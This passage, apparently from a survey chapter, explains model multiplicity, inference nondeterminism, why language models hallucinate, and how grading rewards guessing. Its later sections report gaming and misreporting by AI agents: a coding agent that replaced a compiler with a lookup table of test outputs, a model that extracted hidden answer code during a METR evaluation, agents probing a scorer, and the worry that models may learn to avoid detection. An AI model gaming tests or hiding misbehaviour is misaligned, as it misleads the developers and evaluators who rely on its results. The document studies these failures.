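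*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found less conflict among models that predict reoffending. Two similarly accurate models chosen at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all the models agreed on nearly 70%. The disagreements were mostly about borderline cases, where the choice of model can still decide the outcome. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a lender whose model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would approve.

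A language model's predictions also depend on its random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that separately trained models gave to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. Larger models later grew closer again, but smaller ones never did. Predictions were more similar for common words than for rare ones.

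Models from different developers can disagree for more reasons. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions, and those with accuracy above 60% disagreed on 16% to 38%. Differences in training data and design may explain much of this disagreement, so it doesn't measure underspecification alone.

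Yang and Wang also simulated a study in which software labelled 10,000 patient records for a drug's side effects. The true effect of the drug was 1.0. Labels that were 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Labels that were 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects in patients taking the drug gave 0.37. Labels that were 93.8% accurate but missed 30% of the side effects in the comparison group gave 1.43. Two labelling systems with nearly equal accuracy could lead a researcher to very different conclusions.

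The same problem appeared when eight language models relabeled Russian television news. The original study, which used human labels, found that the broadcaster linked officials more often to good economic news than to bad. Labels from two of the models reversed that result. The eight models were not matched for accuracy on this task, so some may simply have been worse at it.

### One model, different answers

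A single trained model can also give different answers to the same question, because language models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) ran each model with three random seeds. Average accuracy barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.12 points, but only 44% to 84% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, received the same answer every time.

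A model's answers can vary because of rounding, even when its "temperature" is set to zero so that it always takes the most probable token. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of a long sum can still affect the result.

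Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the order changes. Many engineers blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. But repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor gave identical results every time. The usual cause is the way a server handles several users at once:

1. The server groups incoming requests into a batch, whose size depends on how busy it is.
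2. The software divides each long sum among processor cores in a way that suits the batch size.
3. A different division adds the numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding.
4. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the change can swap them, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

The lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". That difference is harmless, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that small rounding differences early in a long chain of reasoning can grow and affect accuracy. Changing the batch size or the number or version of graphics processors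 was enough to alter the answers.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. According to *DiFR* (2025), identical answers are guaranteed only while the model, software and hardware stay the same. Some models also send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and other users' requests can affect which parts have room.

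### When the serving system breaks

Software around a model can also make its answers worse, even when its weights don't change. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described overlapping bugs that had affected its Claude models since August.

One bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long documents. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

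On August 25, a faulty setting on some servers started giving high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. Another update that week exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The fault made a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Engineers had unknowingly hidden the fault in December 2024 with a workaround for a related rounding problem. They removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

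Anthropic's regular evaluations did not pick up the decline users reported. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules made it harder for engineers to examine the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic replaced the fast method with an exact one and promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the systems customers use.

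### What averaging and fixed seeds can cure

Averaging several models reduces the effect of any one seed. If each of M models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

Averaging 15 models cuts the variance to one-fifteenth of a single model's if their errors are independent, but only to about 53% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can't bring the variance below half. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, are especially likely to share errors.

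Taking a majority vote among models can help very little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 language models on Colombian law was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also included weaker models, so shared errors may not fully explain why it did worse than the best model.

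Averaging can also lose the advantage of a good model. D'Amour and colleagues combined their ResNet-50 copies and improved accuracy on ordinary pictures, but on pixelated ones even all 50 together did not beat the best single copy. They recommend choosing among models by testing the behaviour that matters in use. It is hard to know what to test, because success on one of their stress tests was often a poor predictor of success on another.

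Disagreement between models can serve as a warning. Lockfisch and colleagues let groups of up to ten models answer only when all of them agreed, and referred the other cases to a person. The answers the groups gave were more often correct and, for most combinations of dataset and design, more consistent between groups. The groups still got some chest X-rays wrong because every model made the same mistake.

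Fixing the seed helps another researcher repeat a training run, provided the software and hardware also behave identically. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce as much disagreement between models as changing the seed, although this depended on the length of training. A fixed seed doesn't make the resulting model a better choice than the others training could have produced. If a patient's diagnosis depends on the seed, fixing the seed makes the diagnosis repeatable, but the choice of that diagnosis is still arbitrary.

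## Why do language models state falsehoods even when trained on true text?

A language model's answers to a question can vary because it has no basis for any of them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. False statements in the training data cause some hallucinations (plausible falsehoods), but Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-fitted model would hallucinate even if all its training text were true.

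### Fitting a distribution over text

Developers train a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model that imitates a huge collection of text. The second, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant.

Multiplying the probabilities that a base model gives to the successive tokens of a text x gives the probability of the whole text, written p̂(x). If p is the true distribution from which the training text comes, pretraining tries to minimise

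L(p̂) = average over texts x drawn from p of −log p̂(x)

The training loss is the average, over all texts, of the negative natural log of the probability the model gives each one. A text given a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one given 0.01 scores 4.6. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution, p̂, equals the distribution the texts are drawn from, p. It measures how well the model predicts text, regardless of whether the text is true.

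A language model can predict text well and still state falsehoods. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) give the example of a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but if a model writes a whole sentence like this by itself, it will almost always be false, no matter how typical it is of what people post.

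A language model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only repeats true sentences from its training data. Both predict new text very badly, so any proof that base models make errors has to use the fact that base models predict it well.

### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues compare generating true statements with an easier task, recognising them. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number in each. The training text contains only valid statements. Now set a quiz in which half the statements come from the training distribution p and the other half are errors picked from E with equal probability. Any language model can take this quiz. It labels a statement "valid" if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The result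 is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- **err_iiv** is the share of quiz statements that the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- **|V|/|E|** is the ratio of valid statements to errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- **δ** is the calibration term. Take all the statements above the threshold, and compare the total probability that the model gives them with their total probability in real text. δ is the size of the difference.

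The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately:

1. Some false statements are above the threshold, so the model labels them valid. Each comes up in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
2. Some valid statements are below the threshold, so the model labels them errors. Suppose they make up a share q of real text. Half the quiz comes from real text, so they add q/2 to err_iiv, which doubles to q.
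3. By the definition of δ, the model gives the statements below the threshold a total probability of at least q − δ.
4. At most |V| of these statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for no more than |V|/|E|. The remaining probability, at least q − δ − |V|/|E|, belongs to false statements.
5. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

Suppose a source of text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training data include 800 of them. Pairing each person with each date gives 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, ignoring leap years. A model learns the 800 birthdays and gives each a probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the other 20% evenly over all 365 dates for the remaining 200 people, so each of those statements gets a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000.

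The model's only mistakes in the quiz are the 200 true birthdays it rejects, which make up 20% of real text and so 10% of the quiz. The 800 known statements have a total probability of 80% in both the model and real text, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's true error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

### Why calibration matters

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A small δ is a weaker requirement, because δ compares probabilities at only one threshold.

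Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 80% of real text, but the model assigns them a total probability of 90%. Scaling their probabilities down and the others up would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should end training with δ near zero. The argument concerns loss on fresh text from the same source, where a model that had only memorised its training set would do badly.

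OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala see this as an expected side effect of post-training, which reduces hallucinations but also calibration.

Accurate probabilities can still lead to false statements. In the example, the model gives each date a 1/365 chance of being the unknown birthday, which is as accurate as the data allow. But to state a birthday, it has to pick one date, and that date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

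### Facts that appear only once

In practice, nobody can directly count the facts missing from a training set, so Kalai and Vempala estimated their share with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training data contain 100 million mentions of birthdays, and in 20 million of them the person's birthday appears nowhere else. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data do not include that person's birthday. The next mention from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the data do not include.

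The share of training examples that appear exactly once is the singleton rate. For facts with no pattern to learn, Kalai and colleagues show that with 99% probability

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least 18.0%. A calibrated learner exists whose error rate would be at most 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible. The bound is of little use for small datasets. With 10,000 examples, the term containing N is about 0.9, and the bound falls below zero.

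The number of people mentioned only once in the data matters because it indicates how many other people the data have missed. The errors need not be about the people mentioned once, since a model could memorise their birthdays.

Kalai and Vempala's original theorem had the same form, but it assumed that no unseen fact was much more likely than the others, and it did not cover questions put to the model or answers of "I don't know". The 2025 version covers both.

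Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't imply that a model will err on facts that appear many times in its training data. Titles of research articles, for instance, usually recur in indexes, reference lists and their authors' web pages. The invented references that have embarrassed lawyers and scientists therefore need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title alongside everything else it learns. The theorem also doesn't apply to facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic.

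A language model can also state falsehoods for reasons other than a missing fact. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of error to a poor model. Their first bound, which links a model's rate of false statements to how badly it tells true statements from false ones, covers this case too, because a poor model also does badly at telling them apart.

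By the working test, the birthday errors come from a coverage gap rather than biased data. Collecting more text would add some of the missing facts, but also new people who appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items seen once stays roughly constant as the dataset grows.

### Tests that reward guessing

The bound applies to base models, which few people use directly. Post-training could train a model to answer "I don't know", and it does reduce some errors, including common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training doesn't go further because developers want high scores on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

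Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. A guess with a 30% chance of being right, for example, has an expected score of 0.3, while abstaining scores 0.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is c, answering has an expected score of

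c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the target.

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 30% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain grading) | 0 | 0.3 | Guess |
| 25% | 1/3 | 0.07 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | Abstain |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | Abstain |

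The grading method can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If correct answers earn a point and wrong answers earn nothing, a model that abstains when it doesn't know scores 60, while one that guesses scores about 72 and makes about 28 false statements. If a point is deducted for each wrong answer, the guessing model's score falls to about 44, below the other model's 60.

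Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They think more special tests for hallucination will not help much while guessing still improves scores on the main tests, so they want confidence targets added to the main tests instead.

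This is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing the tests cause. Measuring this would require training otherwise identical models with different grading and comparing how often they guess. A model might also guess because it misjudges its own confidence, and penalizing wrong answers would not correct that by itself.

### What happened when wrong answers cost a point

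*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers in its grading but does not change how models are trained. It has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects including law, health and software. Models gain a point for a right answer, lose a point for a wrong one, and get nothing for abstaining or for a partly right answer. The net score is the total points as a percentage of the number of questions. Models cannot search the web and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

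In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that abstained every time would have come fourth. Most models guessed even though they had been told that abstaining was better than being wrong. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. This could be because training had made guessing a habit, but it could also be because the models were overconfident.

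The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81% on the remaining 61%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, not 81%.

Scores have since risen a lot. At one point in 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked first for accuracy on the original questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, and Claude Fable 5.1 later took its place. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the revised set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Subtracting a model's net score from its accuracy gives the share of questions it got wrong.

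| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Original | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 makes far fewer false statements than GPT-5 did, even on harder questions. But when it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains or gives a partly correct one. Much of the progress in the table comes from greater knowledge. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise attributed Claude Fable 5's record score to accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate.

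A model can even improve its score by guessing more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on this test, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 percentage points to 50%. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

Google's newest models abstain much more readily. In *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, Martindale (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon was the model least likely to hallucinate. It and Gemini 4 Argon both have a hallucination rate of 4%, which means that when they don't get an answer fully right, they abstain or are partly right about 96% of the time. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A low rate therefore doesn't require much knowledge, and a model that never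 answered would have a rate of zero.

Direct figures for how often models decline to answer are less common. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a page of charts from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives results for a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model's answers expressed uncertainty on 55.2% of the questions and were wrong on 12.1%, so it answered at most about a third correctly.

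Companies' own figures are hard to compare with these. In September 2026 OpenAI gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company changed them to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that OpenAI had published barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions.

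### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues do not think that language models must state falsehoods. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions correctly and respond "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem, such a program cannot be a calibrated model of ordinary text, but an assistant doesn't have to be one. It is harder to avoid errors while remaining useful. They cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

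Retrieval, which lets a model look up documents before it answers, helps more. A birthday that was missing from the training data may be easy to find on the web. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database built only from the training data could help, since it would preserve facts the model had failed to store. Several studies have found that retrieval reduces hallucinations. When a search finds nothing, however, grading that gives points only for correct answers still rewards a guess, and a search engine will not help a model count letters. Models also sometimes add facts when summarising a document. These errors are not statistically inevitable, because comparing the summary with the document could expose them.

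A separate argument that falsehoods are inevitable comes from the theory of computation. In the proof, every possible program appears infinitely often in a list, and the correct answer to the nth question is defined as something other than the nth program's output. Every program is then wrong on infinitely many questions, whatever its training. Suzuki, He and colleagues (February 2025) accepted this proof in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* but denied that it explains the failures of real systems. An infinite set of questions can still be very unlikely to come up. For example, if people ask question number i with probability (1/2)^i, starting from i = 1, the questions after the 20th together have a probability of about one in a million.

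Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough accurate training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. Their proof uses a program that memorises questions with acceptable answers and returns a blank for any question it has not seen. The amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and the guarantee would require more examples than that. Suzuki and colleagues present the program as a tool for the proof, not a practical design, and they expect real language to need much less data because it has patterns.

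Suzuki and colleagues' result is consistent with the bound for base models. They say Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies when the training data and the real world have different distributions, but the theorem assumes the distributions are the same. The two results differ because of the amount of data. If the training set is so large that almost every fact people ask about appears in it many times, the singleton rate and the lower bound on errors are both close to zero.

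## What happens when the system learns the wrong objective?

Grading that rewards a language model for guessing is one way that training can make a system good at something its designers did not want. In reward hacking, the system scores well on a flawed objective without doing what the designers intended. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the stated objective is right but the system learns a different goal that happened to match it during training.

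*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) notes that the score helps to distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation. A system that hacks its reward gets a high score, while one that has learned the wrong goal gets a low score once conditions change, because it competently pursues something the objective doesn't reward. Correcting the objective can stop reward hacking, but it can't prevent goal misgeneralisation, where the objective was already correct.

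### Proxies that fail when pushed

Designers often can't measure what they want, so they reward a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle through three of the targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

Small changes to the reward can matter. In 1998 researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not punish it for moving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Suppose the agent earns one point per metre of progress and its circle has a radius of 20 metres. On each lap it earns 40 points for getting 40 metres closer, then loses no points for moving 40 metres away. Deducting a point for each metre lost would make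 every lap worth zero.

A proxy can look excellent on ordinary cases and still fail when a system optimises it hard. Suppose a chemist wants a molecule that dissolves in fat, but not so readily that it is useless as a drug. A program scores each molecule by n, the number of carbon atoms in its chain, but the molecule's real usefulness is n − n²/20.

| Carbon atoms (the program's score) | Real usefulness |
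|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 40 | −40 |

Suppose the chemist's existing molecules are the four with 2 to 8 carbon atoms. Among these, score and usefulness have a correlation of 0.98. The best molecule has 10 carbon atoms, so raising the score a little also helps. But the score keeps rising after that, so a program free to try any length will go past the best molecule. More data on molecules with 2 to 8 carbon atoms would not lower the correlation. Like the adversary that steers KataGo into building loops, the program creates its own distribution shift by moving to cases nobody has checked.

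In *SpecBench*, a test of coding agents, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that, for almost any proxy reward, a change in behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The reason is roughly geometric. An agent's behaviour can be described by a list x of how often each possible event occurs. The true and proxy rewards are then weighted sums, r · x and p · x. If both rewards can vary and they don't rank all behaviours in the same order, some change in x will raise p · x while lowering r · x. This does not prove that training will find such a change.

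### Molecules no chemist would want

Programs that design molecules have made much the same mistake as the one in the table. These programs are often tested with a score based on how much more readily a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. A very long carbon chain scores very highly, although it looks nothing like a typical training molecule. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) shows that many models raise the score by departing from the patterns in their training data. The paper's method, which limits the search to realistic molecules, did at least as well as the leading methods at improving existing molecules.

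Early molecule generators produced compounds that were hard to make or would quickly break apart in the body. According to the 2019 review *Deep learning for molecular design*, better reward functions greatly reduced these problems, but the molecules still lacked diversity and novelty.

Better scoring has not ended the problem. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called ether0 on 640,730 chemistry problems, using automatic checks to decide which answers to reward. For several tasks, the checks also tested whether a proposed molecule could plausibly be made. The model still gave answers containing undesirable chemical groups on some open-ended tasks.

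The researchers removed those answers before using the rest to train a combined model. They also added a bonus for molecule quality in the last steps of the final round of reinforcement learning, to keep the undesirable groups from returning. Filtering the examples was not enough, because the model generates new answers during reinforcement learning and is rewarded for whatever passes the checks. Some of the checks, including the solubility predictor, were learned models, so training could also reward answers that they misjudged.

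### Programs that pass the tests

Software engineers use automated tests as a proxy for a working program. Zhao and colleagues measured how far coding agents exploit this proxy on 30 large tasks, ranging from a program that reads a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. The researchers defined the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

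In one task, OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a compiler for the programming language C. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software that chose between the versions kept the table version because it compared only visible scores.

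Such blatant cases were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as a moderate form of reward hacking, though they say it was not deliberate. An agent unable to build the whole system would produce the same gap, so the gap measures how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, not how often agents cheat. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size, although size predicted the gap only roughly.

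When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. More informative tests help much more when an agent could do the work but has had no reason to than when the work is too hard for it.

### When a model does the grading

Some answers, such as medical advice, have no simple automatic test, so developers often use another language model to grade them. That model has weaknesses too, and training reinforces whatever raises the grader's score for an answer, including ways of exploiting those weaknesses.

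*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders that checked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. The weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements. The scores it gave the system rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger grader, which agreed with the panel on 92% of judgements, reduced the hacking, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria that this grader newly marked as met.

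Too much training against a faulty grader can also undo earlier progress. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tracked models as they learned mathematics and used GPT-4o as an independent check on their rewards. The independent score eventually diverged from the training reward and fell steeply near the end of training. A developer watching only the training reward would have missed the decline.

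### Cheating on capability tests

Reward hacking also distorts measurements of what a finished model can do. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

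| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. Even the lowest has a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard software, though METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

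Agents may also try to learn about the scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined agents that had broken the rules of an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. Their rule-breaking seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answer keys. A flaw in the scorer could help with every task it grades, not just the questions covered by one answer key.

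Some models cheat much less than others. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models still completed 86% and 89% of the tasks, so they did not need the exploits to do well. But a low rate on one test is not enough to show that a developer's models rarely cheat. Anthropic's coding agent, running the later Opus 4.6, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points on SpecBench, though that measure also counts failures that nobody would call cheating. METR adds that it may become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

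### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the aim exactly. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which varied in many ways but always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

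The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent is meant to learn to reach the coin, but on every training level the best way to do that is also the best way to reach the right-hand end. The rewards therefore don't favour learning one objective over the other, which is underspecification applied to goals. Langosco and colleagues expect training to settle on whichever goal is easier to learn, and moving right is simpler than recognising a coin.

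Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent reached the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved or jumped to the right, whatever was on the screen. Most of the coins the agent reached had been in its way, and its small advantage could come from being better at avoiding enemies and obstacles.

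Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the agent had learned in place of "reach the coin". The agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. The actor had learned to go right even though the critic had learned to value the wall, so anyone relying on the critic's predictions would have misjudged what the agent would do.

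The same thing happened with other goals. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

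An agent that wanders aimlessly after its environment changes has lost its competence, which is a different failure from learning the wrong objective. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues compared how likely a path would be if the agent were pursuing a goal with how likely it would be if the agent were following fixed reactions to its surroundings. They tested the method on paths they constructed in a small grid. It gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking for paths that led to the wrong place and 7% for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

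### How much variety is enough?

A little of the right variety in training can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The maze task required more variety. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using that location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

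This remedy depends on someone noticing which two things always occur together in training. The 100,000 CoinRun levels were already diverse, but the coin was at the end of every one.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to make the agent detect on its own that its goal was ambiguous. Their method, ACE, compared training levels with 50 new ones, for which it received no rewards, and produced two guesses about the goal. An agent that pursued both reached the coin in 65.42% of levels. After a person chose which of two pictures showed success, further practice on the new levels raised this to 71.70%. The evidence comes from a single game, and the method is proprietary, so it is hard for others to check.

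### Is a convenient label biased data?

Whether to attribute these failures to the data sometimes depends on what counts as data. The CoinRun rewards were all correct, but it is debatable whether the training levels were unrepresentative, as it is with any other distribution shift.

A system can learn the wrong objective when its labels measure something other than what its users want to know. Suppose a hospital wants to find the patients who most need extra care, but trains a model to predict medical costs because costs are easy to look up. Two groups of patients are equally ill, but one lives far from any clinic and gets less treatment, so its patients cost $3,000 a year each instead of $5,000. If the hospital offers extra care to everyone with predicted costs above $4,000, a perfectly accurate model will select everyone in the nearer group and no one in the more distant one.

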